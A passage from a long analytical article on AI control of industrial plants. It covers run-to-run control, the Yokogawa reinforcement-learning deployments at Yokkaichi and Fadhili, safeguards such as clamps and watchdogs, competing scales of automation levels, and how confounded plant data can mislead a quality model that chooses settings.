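Shine, in *Tuning out the noise in the industrial AI landscape*, imagines a model that accurately works out how to run a plant but advises the operator to change a dozen variables every five minutes. That is 144 changes an hour, or one every 25 seconds for the whole shift, which she thinks is too much to ask of even the best operator. At Level 3, the operator could release all 12 changes with one button instead of typing them in, but would still have to judge 12 new values every five minutes.

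Advice also goes out of date. If a rain shower cools a process for ten minutes, a correction the operator enters after fifteen minutes may push it in the wrong direction.

Shine works for Imubit, which sells AI controllers that send new targets to a plant's control system minute by minute. The company claims to have more than 100 of them running in closed loop. She presents vendors that offer only advice as lacking the technology or plant knowledge to go further. Her example is hypothetical, and how convincing it is depends on how often settings need to change. An extrusion line running one product from one batch of granulate may need only a few corrections per shift, which an operator can easily enter by hand. The argument is much stronger for a refinery unit where many settings interact and conditions change often.

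### Run-to-run control in chip making

Chip makers already let software choose settings that affect product quality. In run-to-run control, a program adjusts a machine's recipe between production runs, using measurements of what the machine has just made. The industry had widely accepted this method by 2015, when *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015) examined the conditions under which it becomes unstable.

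Suppose a machine deposits a film on silicon wafers, and the setting *u* is the deposition time in seconds. The controller predicts the thickness with a straight line:

predicted thickness = *bu* + *â*

Here *b* is the thickness the model expects each second to add. The offset *â* is the controller's running estimate of everything else that shifts the result, such as wear in the machine. To hit a target thickness *T*, the controller solves the equation for the setting:

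*u* = (*T* − *â*) / *b*

After the run, someone measures the actual thickness *Y*, and the controller updates its offset:

new *â* = *ω*(*Y* − *bu*) + (1 − *ω*)*â*

The weight *ω* lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the latest measurement counts. Older measurements count for less with every run, so engineers call this an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA.

Say the target is 500 nanometres, *b* is 5 nanometres per second, *ω* is 0.4 and the offset starts at zero. The controller sets 100 seconds, but the film comes out at 480 nanometres. The new offset is 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 0 = −8, so the next setting is (500 + 8) / 5 = 101.6 seconds. If nothing else changes, the next film will measure 488 nanometres and the one after that 492.8. Each run removes 40 per cent of the remaining error. A larger *ω* would remove it faster, but the controller would also react more to random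 measurement errors.

The model can be quite wrong and still work. If the real machine is *ξ* times as sensitive to the setting as the model assumes, each run multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *ξω*. When *ω* is 0.4, the error shrinks as long as the machine is less than five times as sensitive as the model assumes. At six times, the factor is −1.4, so each film misses the target by more than the last, alternating above and below it.

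Late measurements reduce this margin. Ai and colleagues note that chip plants mostly measure wafers away from the machine, often slowly, and that operators sometimes skip the measurement. By their equations, the limit falls from five times to 3.5 times if every result arrives one run late.

Run-to-run control is a good precedent for adjusting machine settings automatically, even where quality results come only after the run. It is a weaker precedent for AI, because it uses a two-number model, and engineers can calculate in advance how wrong that model can be before the control becomes unstable. There is no such simple formula for a model trained by trial and error on dozens of readings.

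### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

AI of that second sort has adjusted two valves since 2022 at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which JSR owned until April of that year. The valves serve a distillation column that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. If the liquid level in the column fluctuates, the butadiene may be less pure. The column gets its heat partly from steam, which costs money, and partly from the waste heat of other processes, which varies. Rain and changes in air temperature also disturb the column.

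Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, approached JSR in 2020 because it wanted to prove that AI could control a plant directly. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff quickly thought of this column. They had tried to automate the two valves with advanced process control and with the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs its ordinary controllers, but neither had worked.

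Operators therefore adjusted both valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's 2026 users' conference. Sakura said the company looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action, had useful data, and offered a real gain in stability, quality or energy use. It did not want to replace controllers that already worked well.

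Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes means eight changes an hour, far fewer than Shine's 144, and operators had managed this for years. The case for automation was that the work never stopped, results depended on who was on shift, and people found it hard to move two valves together.

#### How the AI learned and how the plant checked it

Yokogawa used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a form of reinforcement learning it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop FKDPP at the institute, considers reward design the key to the method. For example, if the reward were based only on steam savings, the program could learn to save steam even if purity fell.

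Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, describe a close relative of FKDPP. The "factorial" part breaks one large choice into smaller ones. Ten valves with five possible moves each have nearly ten million combinations of moves, but only 50 individual moves. The "kernel" part lets the program judge a new situation by its similarity to earlier ones, and dynamic policy programming keeps the learning stable when there are few trials. In a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, their method performed about as well as a state-of-the-art controller that relied on a model of the process.

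The Yokkaichi program also learned on a simulator, so its early mistakes wasted no butadiene. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president, says FKDPP needs about 30 learning trials. Engineers then ran the trained model on records of past operation, checking especially what it would have done when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. If its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the engineers retrained it.

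For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the DCS. Sakura said the long review period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. The project went from level 2 to level 4 without a confirmation stage, as Phister had recommended in 1959.

#### Thirty-five days, then a year

The AI controlled the column's valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies had decided that the trial would succeed only if the AI ran the column for at least 30 days before a scheduled shutdown. By the companies' account, nobody took over by hand and all the product met its specification.

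One member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that operators phoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. So the AI ran without a takeover partly because the operators held back. A stop button is a weaker safeguard than it appears if operators feel they must phone a manager before pressing it.

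The trial resumed after the shutdown and continued for almost a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the AI had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control, and that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. According to a footnote, the baseline was the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the 40 per cent saving does not apply to the whole plant. Sakura said in 2026 that the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without any problem related to the model.

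The accounts differ on how well the model worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. In the later interview article, Yokogawa says it used data from the first trial to improve the model and started a more stable version in April 2022. Both statements could be true if the old version still worked and the new one was better. In that case, the long trial tested a revised model, so it is weaker evidence of whether an unrevised one would keep working through a year of changes.

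The 35 days of perfect product are also weaker evidence for the AI than they seem. The Yokogawa vice president writes that the column had produced good butadiene under manual control, apart from occasional brief upsets, and that the AI's output matched average periods of normal operation. Operators might have done equally well over an ordinary five weeks, so the steam savings are the stronger result.

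Even those savings don't show that the plant needed automatic control to get them. The published comparison is with operators who chose the valve settings themselves. A fairer test of the argument against advice would compare automatic control with the six months in which operators entered the AI's values by hand, but the companies give no steam figure for those months. If operators were already saving 35 per cent of the steam that way, automatic control would mainly have saved labour.

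### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Several FKDPP agents, programs that each control part of the process, now adjust the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Such a unit washes the gas with a solution of amines, which absorb the acid gases, and uses steam to clean the solution for reuse.

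Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it and evaluated their reliability. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that engineers tested the agents on a wide range of simulated disturbances and checked how they behaved near the limits. The companies then extended AI control one section at a time until it covered the unit's core process. Neither account mentions a period when operators carried out the agents' advice by hand, so the simulator may have had to provide evidence that the Yokkaichi plant got from operators.

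Yokogawa claimed that the agents reduced amine and steam use by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use by about 5 per cent, with far fewer manual interventions. It called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. It did not say how long the agents had been running or how it had adjusted the comparison for changes in the gas or the weather.

### Who has checked the results

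The performance figures for both plants come from Yokogawa and its customers. Control Global produced its article with Yokogawa's support. The engineers who present the Yokkaichi results in *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) work for Yokogawa or one of its subsidiaries. A research firm, IoT Analytics, supported the 2023 claim that no other plant had formally adopted reinforcement learning for direct control, but it searched public sources and did not measure steam.

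Japan's economy ministry subsidised the first trial, and the system appears in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). The summary describes the system at a stage when operators still decided on every change. It lists what the system should achieve, such as staying within the equipment's safe range, but does not report whether it did. Inclusion in the summary is not an outside audit, because the guidelines behind it are meant for companies to use on their own AI, as the Fire and Disaster Management Agency explained in *On the Distribution of the Guidelines on AI Reliability Assessment in Plant Safety* (2020).

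Four years of routine use is still meaningful evidence, because a company that depends on its butadiene would probably have stopped using a controller that regularly spoiled it. But a plant deciding whether to copy the project can't tell from these sources how much it would save, or how many similar projects failed without being publicized.

### How the limits work

Supporters of closed-loop control surround the model with several simpler mechanisms that don't depend on it being right, so a plant doesn't have to trust it completely.

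When a model outputs a setpoint of 230 °C for an extruder zone with a limit of 210 °C, the control system lowers it to 210 °C, which engineers call clamping. A rate limit then spreads the change over time. If the setpoint starts at 200 °C and may rise by at most 2 °C every five minutes, it takes 25 minutes to reach 210 °C. If a faulty sensor caused the change, the operator has some time to notice before the zone gets much hotter.

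Engineers have a reason to put these limits outside the model. Designers often train a reinforcement learner to respect a limit by subtracting reward when it exceeds that limit, but the learner may still exceed it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes hard constraints as still a major challenge for reinforcement learning in process control.

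Another mechanism, a watchdog, guards against a model that stops working. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP running on its own station, which exchanges data with the DCS. If such a station froze, the DCS might go on applying its last output for hours while the process changed. With a watchdog, the AI's computer sends a signal that changes every few seconds, and the control system disconnects the AI if the signal stops changing.

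Something else must then take control. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. An AI there decides when to run two combined heat and power units and a boiler, and when to store heat. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, the previous rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range. Local controllers run the pumps and valves throughout.

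Before the AI, no automatic controller had ever worked on the Yokkaichi column. Operators can stop the AI at any time, but they must then adjust the valves themselves, and after four years of automatic control they may be out of practice.

Existing interlocks stay unchanged when a plant adds AI. At the Yokkaichi plant, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. The plant kept its alarms and interlocks active and added rule-based limits on the AI.

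The ministries' summary describes a further safeguard in a system that the oil company ENEOS Corporation was developing with the AI company Preferred Networks. The system sends its output straight to the plant and is supposed to warn when the process has moved outside the conditions it was trained on. Limits on individual settings can't provide this warning, because an unusual raw material can make an ordinary setting wrong. But the AI itself produces the warning, and the developers acknowledge that it will sometimes classify unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

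### When every setting is within its limits

Clamps and watchdogs are better at preventing damage than at protecting quality. An extruder may run well at a high screw speed with hot zones, or at a low speed with cool zones. If a model combines the high speed with the cool zones, both settings are within their limits, but the extruder may produce only scrap. No clamp or watchdog reacts, because each value is permitted and the computer is working normally.

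The Darmstadt experiment shows that a controller can run stably and still perform poorly. In a 90-day simulation, the AI outperformed the rule-based controller. Energy cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8.8, and the supply fell short of its target temperature by 0.9 °C instead of 1.1. Lademann and colleagues describe the AI's operation as stable in three-day trials on the real system, but its energy cost 8.6 cents against 8.3 for the old controller, and its temperature shortfall was 3.5 °C against 1.1.

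The researchers had calibrated the simulator with real data, and over two days it came within about 6 per cent of the measured electricity and gas totals. That was not accurate enough for the AI's advantage to carry over to the real system. In both settings, the AI also behaved oddly, frequently switching the heat storage between charging and discharging while leaving one of the two heat and power units off. The trials were short and covered one heating network, but the researchers were reporting on their own group's controller and had no product to sell. Their result also fits Sakura's advice to leave working controllers alone, since the AI in Darmstadt, unlike the one in Yokkaichi, was tested against a good controller.

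Supporters can reply that a plant can set limits on results as well as settings. For example, if the extruder's melt pressure stays outside its acceptable range for two minutes, the control system can disconnect the AI and restore the last settings that worked. Engineers can also confine the AI to combinations of settings close to those that have already made good product. Operators produce scrap too, so the AI's scrap rate should be compared with theirs.

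This protection also reduces what the AI can gain. The Darmstadt group made operation steadier by allowing the AI only a few fixed settings for each unit, but this left less room for improvement. An AI that may only use combinations the operators have already tried can be faster and more consistent than they are, but it can't discover much.

Limits on results also work only if the plant can measure those results quickly, as it can with the level in a distillation column. A paper mill that waits for laboratory tests could still let AI adjust its settings, but it would have to keep each change small enough that customers would accept a whole reel made at the new settings.

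## The case against ranking systems on one scale

Advocates of advice-only AI and advocates of direct machine control disagree about how far a plant should move along the four levels. Other researchers object to ranking systems on a single scale. In their view, one number doesn't show which part of the job the machine does, who can step in, or what information the operator and the software need about each other.

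Strobhar's two operators both ran units that would be at level 4, but only one of them understood what the software was doing. A manager who knew only the level of automation could not have told which unit had the better operator.

### Ten levels for undersea vehicles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. In the condensed version that researchers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it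 decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Most of the factory levels fit on this scale. Suggestion covers levels 2 to 4, confirmed setting matches level 5, and automatic adjustment covers levels 7 to 10. The ten levels also make distinctions that the factory scale misses. On an extruder, for instance, a new screw speed might take effect after two minutes unless the operator objects. An operator busy at another machine may never see the proposal, yet the factory scale has no separate level for this arrangement. It also doesn't distinguish a model that reports every change from one that reports nothing.

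Prediction, the lowest factory level, fits badly on the ten-level scale. The scale mainly ranks how a computer helps to choose and carry out an action, and prediction comes before both. A model that predicts the effect of a change the operator is considering offers no alternatives, so it would share level 1 with a machine that has no AI.

### Four functions, rated separately

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions and gave each its own level of automation. The functions are acquiring information (sensing and recording what is happening), analysing it (including predicting what will happen next), selecting a decision, and acting on it. They wanted designers to decide how far to automate each function, because automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace them.

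The factory levels look like this in their scheme:

| Factory level | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a setting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | Sensors and operator | AI predicts quality | Operator | Operator enters it |
| 2. Suggestion | Sensors and operator | AI predicts quality | AI proposes, operator chooses | Operator enters it |
| 3. Confirmed setting | Sensors and operator | AI predicts quality | AI proposes one, operator accepts or refuses | System enters it |
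| 4. Automatic adjustment | Sensors and operator | AI predicts quality | AI | System enters it |

The step from level 1 to level 2 changes how the plant selects a setting, because the model now proposes the values, although the operator still types them in. The step from level 2 to level 3 mainly changes how the plant enters the setting. If the level 2 system already proposed only one setting at a time, the plant could keep the same model and proposals, and the operator would just no longer type in the values. The step to level 4 changes selection again, because the operator can no longer refuse a setting before it takes effect.

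These steps therefore need different preparation. Before moving from level 1 to level 2, a plant needs to know that the model is accurate for settings the model finds by itself. Before moving to level 3, the plant also needs a reliable connection between the model and the controllers, and an operator who will read each proposal as carefully as when they had to type it in.

The column for acquiring information is the same in every row, but plants differ greatly in how they acquire it. If the extruder and the paper mill both ran at level 3, the mill's operator might have to confirm a second change before the laboratory had measured the effect of the first.

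Some ordinary arrangements don't appear in the table. On many machines, an operator picks a product from a list and the control system loads a stored set of values. This automates entering the values but leaves the choice to people. At level 2, software helps with the choice and a person enters the values, so neither arrangement is more automated than the other overall.

One system is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as automated in all four functions and more so in at least one. The four factory levels pass this test because each step up gives the system more work in at least one function and less in none. A plant can therefore rank them without deciding how much each function should count. But these levels are only one way to increase automation across the four functions, and a plant could choose others.

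Researchers still disagree about scales, even with automation divided into four functions. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, recombined the functions into a single "degree of automation". EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue on the subject that opened with David Kaber of North Carolina State University questioning how useful such frameworks are to designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

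Jamieson and Skraaning largely agreed with Kaber. They too thought that models of how a person processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and the four functions follow a theory of this kind. If this criticism is right, the table still shows accurately who does what at each factory level, but a plant can't use it to predict how well its operators will perform.

### Where later scales put a system that waits

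Researchers have continued to publish single scales, and they disagree about where to put a system that waits for approval.

*Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (2023) is a white paper from AIM-NET, a network of European research organisations that includes the Dutch institute TNO. It uses five levels from the EU-funded project ConnectedFactories 2: Humans in Control, AI Assistance, AI Recommendation, Collaborative AI and AI in Control. Judging by the names, a system that waits for approval could be AI Recommendation, because a person decides, or Collaborative AI, because the system then carries out the decision. Human approval appears elsewhere in the white paper, in a list of requirements that also includes running time and delays.

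AIM-NET presents the five levels as degrees of maturity, which suggests that a plant should aim for the top one. But the paper mill might have an excellent model and still keep it at the recommendation level because its quality results come late.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out four levels of AI autonomy for developers and auditors. At the lowest level, human control, an AI application only assists and can't start any further action until a user confirms it. At the next, human-in-the-loop, the application is semi-autonomous but still can't complete a task without human operation or confirmation. A system that waits for approval could therefore belong to either level.

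The description of human-in-the-loop also covers users later correcting or overriding decisions the application made automatically. In a factory, confirming a setting beforehand is very different from correcting it afterwards, because the machine may already have made scrap. An engineer who reads "human-in-the-loop" in a supplier's documents would have to ask which the supplier means.

The remaining Fraunhofer levels are human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. At the human-on-the-loop level, people mainly supervise, as when an operator oversees automatic adjustment. At the human-out-of-the-loop level, they decide only whether to use the system and perhaps what goal to give it. The catalogue's examples of this level include a robot vacuum cleaner.

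Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Two of the five levels involve approval. At level 1, the user does the planning, and the agent waits for approval before taking any action it suggests. At level 4, the agent plans and works alone, and asks the user only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.

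Both kinds of agent could show the extruder operator the same confirmation button. The first would occasionally offer help while the operator ran the line. The second would run the line all shift, needing confirmation only for temperature changes of more than 5 °C. On the factory scale, the second agent would be at level 4 for small changes and level 3 for large ones.

A system that waits for approval ranks fifth out of ten on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and first or fourth out of five on Feng and colleagues' scale. A supplier who advertises "level 4" without naming the scale therefore tells a plant very little.

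### Designing around interdependence

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) go further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* and reject the idea of clearly separated levels. They were responding to a report on autonomy by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The myths they list include the beliefs that autonomy has only one dimension and that full autonomy removes the need for people to collaborate with the machine.

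On the first point, they distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. An accurate model that may only make suggestions has a lot of self-sufficiency but little self-directedness. A crude model with permission to change any setting has the reverse and is more dangerous, but a scale that measures only permission would rank it higher.

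Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the article, worked with Bradshaw and others on an alternative they call coactive design. It starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other to get a job done. The designer breaks the job into tasks and works out who can do each one alone, who needs help and who could provide it. The interface then has to support those relationships. Each side must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary.

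Suppose a model controls the extruder at level 4 and a cooling fan fails. The operator needs to see which reading the model is responding to and what it is about to change, and needs a way to make it hold one zone steady during the repair. The model also needs an input showing that the fan is out of service, perhaps from a button on the operator's screen. The term "automatic adjustment" does not specify any of these requirements.

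The need for such support can grow as the AI does more. Operators who enter every setting by hand know what has changed. Once the model makes the changes, the designer has to give them that knowledge another way. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask about stopping the AI had the authority to stop it, but could not predict its behavior well enough to know whether they should.

The drawback is that a designer would have to analyse every task on every line, and do so again after a major change. The result would also be hard to compare between plants, since it would be a long table rather than a single number.

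### Which loop the operator is in

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, because companies can make a system sound safe by mentioning a person without explaining what that person does. Part of the problem, they argue, is that the phrase mixes up two kinds of loop. A person kept "in the loop" by colleagues receives information and usually doesn't have to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what its sensors measure.

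According to Wilson and colleagues, most AI systems that make decisions contain no control loop, because they take in information from many places and don't routinely send the decision back to them. They accept the phrase "human in the loop" for a machine in which a person is part of the path between the sensors and the actuators, the parts that move or heat things. Their example of such a system comes from a diagram by Sheridan.

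This exception covers most of what the four factory levels describe. The extruder's pressure sensor sends readings to the model, the model proposes a screw speed, and the new speed changes the pressure. At level 3, the operator is part of that loop, because the speed doesn't change until they confirm it.

The distinction between the information loop and the control loop is still useful in a factory. An operator at level 4 may be in the information loop, seeing every reading and change, but outside the control loop. At the paper mill, an operator at level 3 could be in the opposite position, with the power to approve each change but no recent measurement of quality.

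Wilson and colleagues also want anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence for it. Both questions apply in factories, where an operator who confirms every proposal without reading it is in the control loop but has no effect on the settings.

### What a simple scale is good for

Defenders of levels can answer that a plant needs something simple enough to use on shift, because an operator who takes over a line has to know at once whether the machine may change a setting without confirmation. An interdependence analysis may have produced a better screen, but the operator can't consult the analysis during a shift change. Official standards have used scales too. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, includes a table of automation levels from high to low.

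Even detailed schemes need a short record of authority. Poretschkin and colleagues ask for a plan of roles that states which activities, such as overwriting the AI's output, require authorisation. Beyond stating the level of authority, developers must justify it, describe how users can recognise errors, and examine whether people could take over at short notice, including after long use of the system.

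Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. A plant could keep a similar record so that permission granted for one granulate and model version did not carry over unnoticed to the next.

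The criticism is strongest when a level is used to measure risk, maturity or the operator's understanding. It is much weaker when the four levels are used to record permission, because they consistently rank how much a person must do before a setting changes. Giving a whole production line one level and recording nothing more would be a mistake.

A better record would have one row for each setting. On the extruder, it might allow the model to change one zone temperature by up to 2 °C without confirmation, require confirmation for larger changes, and allow the model only to suggest changes to the screw speed. Each row could also list who may override the model, which measurement reveals a mistake, and how long that measurement takes. Because the settings interact, the plant would also need a rule for changing several at once.

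## Can a model that predicts quality also choose good settings?

A plant should let a model change settings only if the model can choose good ones. From level 2 upwards, software chooses settings by trying many of them on the model and picking those with the best predicted quality. But a model can predict past production almost perfectly and still recommend settings that make the product worse.

Operators' habits can make a useful adjustment look harmful in the records. A search through many settings also tends to pick settings whose quality the model overestimates, and it can select ones that nobody has tried. Plants can guard against all of these problems, though much of the evidence for the remedies comes from simulations.

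### How a rule-based model predicts quality

A quality model needs as input both the conditions, such as the material and humidity, and the settings the operator is considering. The learning classifier system proposed for REHAU's extruder would use if-then rules to predict quality from these inputs. Each rule has a range for every input and a simple formula that applies when the inputs fall within those ranges.

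Suppose an operator wants to know the melt pressure at a screw speed of 52 revolutions per minute with one zone at 200 °C. Two rules cover this case (the numbers are invented):

- If the speed is between 40 and 60 and the zone is between 190 and 205 °C, the pressure in bar is 150 + 2 × (speed − 50).
- If the speed is between 50 and 70 and the zone is between 195 and 215 °C, the pressure in bar is 160 + (speed − 50).

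The rules predict 154 and 162 bar. The system takes a weighted average, in which a rule with smaller errors on past runs counts for more. Heider, Pätzel and Hähner (2020), in *SupRB*, made each rule's weight proportional to 1/(*e* + 1), where *e* is the average of the rule's squared errors. If *e* is 1 for the rule that predicts 154 bar and 5 for the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined prediction is 156 bar. In general,

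*q̂*(*x*, *a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *q̂*ᵢ(*x*, *a*)

Here *x* stands for the conditions and *a* for the settings. Each *q̂*ᵢ is the prediction of one matching rule, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.

*Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) describes how a later version of the software learns its rules. The software places a new rule around a past run that the current rules predict badly. It then widens the rule's ranges step by step and keeps the variant that best balances small errors against wide coverage. A separate procedure picks a small set of rules that predict well together. The software alternated between these two steps 32 times, producing 128 rules to choose from. It also gives more weight to rules that match more past runs.

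The researchers compared SupRB with XCSF, an established rule-learning system, on four public datasets. XCSF had smaller errors on two and SupRB on one, while the difference on the fourth, which covers concrete strength, was not statistically significant. These tests measured only prediction, as did the later comparison at REHAU in which SupRB outperformed mainstream methods.

Each rule also has an error estimate, and *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* warns that rules with a high expected error might provide poor settings.

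Overall accuracy can hide such weak spots, especially where defects are rare. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that injection moulding records contain far more good parts than bad ones because the defect rate is low. If one part in a hundred is defective, a model that always predicts a good part is right 99 per cent of the time, but it can't help anyone choose a setting.

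### From prediction to search

At level 2, the software looks for the settings with the best predicted quality under the current conditions:

*â*(*x*) = argmax *q̂*(*x*, *a*), for *a* within the operating limits

"Argmax" means the settings *a* that give the highest value. On the REHAU line, quality would depend on how close the predicted pressure is to its target. Software can solve simple formulas exactly. For complicated ones, it can start from many settings and improve each one in small steps.

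The form of the rules matters more for a search than for a prediction. A straight-line formula always has its highest value at the edge of the permitted range, so a search for the highest quality would push every setting to a limit. Heider and colleagues therefore used curved formulas in 2020. The 2022 version went back to straight lines because they are easier to understand. Straight lines are less of a problem if the model predicts pressure and the target is in the middle of the range. But with eight parameters, many combinations will have the same predicted pressure, so the prediction alone can't be used to choose between them.

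The 2020 version also averaged the best settings from different rules. If one rule's best setting is the lowest permitted temperature and another's is the highest, the average falls in the middle, which is neither rule's best setting and may be the worst for both.

Data from past runs can be used to test a model's predictions but not the settings it recommends, because operators chose the settings in those runs. A shadow test records the model's recommendations without carrying them out, so it doesn't show what quality they would have produced either. To test the recommendations, Heider and colleagues compare the actual quality at the recommended setting with that at the best possible setting. This requires knowing the true quality at any setting, which is normally possible only in a simulation.

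They ran such a test on 30 simulated 3D-printing processes. Each had five conditions, such as material and humidity, and six settings, such as extrusion temperature and fan speed. SupRB learned from 2,000 examples of each process, without measurement noise. At its best, it predicted quality about as well as a neural network trained on the same data, but it chose worse settings. The researchers attributed SupRB's shortcomings to its deliberately simple design. Still, the models differed in how well they chose settings even though their prediction errors were similar and no operator's habits had distorted the data.

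### When operators' habits mislead the model

Suppose moisture in plastic granulate causes scrap, and operators can reduce the scrap by drying the granulate for longer. Let *z* be the wetness of a batch, from 0 for dry to 2 for very wet, and let *u* be the extra drying time, which the plant limits to between 0 and 4 hours. The true relationship is

scrap in per cent = 4 + 4*z* − *u*

Each unit of wetness adds four percentage points of scrap, and each hour of drying removes one. Operators know that wet batches need more drying, so they set the drying time in hours, *u*, to twice the wetness, *z*. They avoid drying for longer because that would delay production. The plant records the drying time and the scrap, but not the wetness, which operators judge from experience.

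In every recorded batch, *z* is therefore half of *u*. Putting *u*/2 in place of *z* gives 4 + 2*u* − *u*, so the records fit

scrap in per cent = 4 + *u*

Dry batches got no extra drying and had 4 per cent scrap, while the wettest got four hours of extra drying and had 8 per cent scrap. A model trained on these records learns that drying causes scrap. It also passes tests on past runs left out of its training, because operators dried wetter batches for longer in those runs too.

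An operator would dry a batch with *z* = 1 for two hours and get 6 per cent scrap. The search lowers *u* from 2 to 0 because the model predicts 4 per cent scrap there, but scrap rises to 8 per cent. Operating limits don't prevent this, because *u* = 0 is a normal setting for a dry batch. At level 1, an operator who asked about skipping the drying would get the same wrong prediction, but few would ask.

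An experienced operator would probably refuse to skip the drying, but a similar mistake would be harder to see with eight parameters that affect each other. The head of REHAU's data lab raised this concern in the interviews and wanted process engineers involved early, because the data might contain correlations that weren't causal.

To optimise settings, a plant needs to know the distribution of the quality *Y* when someone sets *X* to the value *x*, which *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) writes as P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)). An ordinary model estimates P(*Y* | *X* = *x*), the distribution in runs where *X* happened to have that value. In the drying example, runs with *u* = 0 had 4 per cent scrap because their granulate was dry, but setting *u* to 0 does not make the granulate dry.

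More data of the same kind won't correct the error. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (2026) shows this with a simulation from outside manufacturing, in which a common cause affects both an input and the outcome. A model fitted to the observed data explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the outcome. It implied that raising the input by one unit would lower the outcome by 0.97, but raising it by one unit in the simulation increased the outcome by 2. The estimate hardly varied between samples, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.016, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the error.

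Measuring wetness may not be enough either. If operators follow *u* = 2*z* exactly, the formulas 4 + 4*z* − *u* and 4 + *u* fit the records equally well, as do many others. The data can separate the effects of wetness and drying only if batches of the same wetness sometimes get different drying times.

Good control can also hide a setting's effect completely. If operators dried each batch just enough to cancel its wetness (*u* = 4*z*), scrap would stay at 4 per cent whatever the drying time, and drying would seem from the records to make no difference. Similarly, when an automatic controller holds a temperature steady, the temperature still affects quality but varies too little for its effect to show.

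*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) simulates batch plants that include this problem. The plants also have unmeasured raw-material properties, such as purity, that make several sensor readings change together. Ziletti tested eight methods of finding the variables that directly affect a target such as quality, and all of them performed worse as these difficulties were combined. The task was to find causes, not to choose settings, but a model that mistakes a correlated variable for a cause will adjust the wrong variable.

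### Trials that separate settings from conditions

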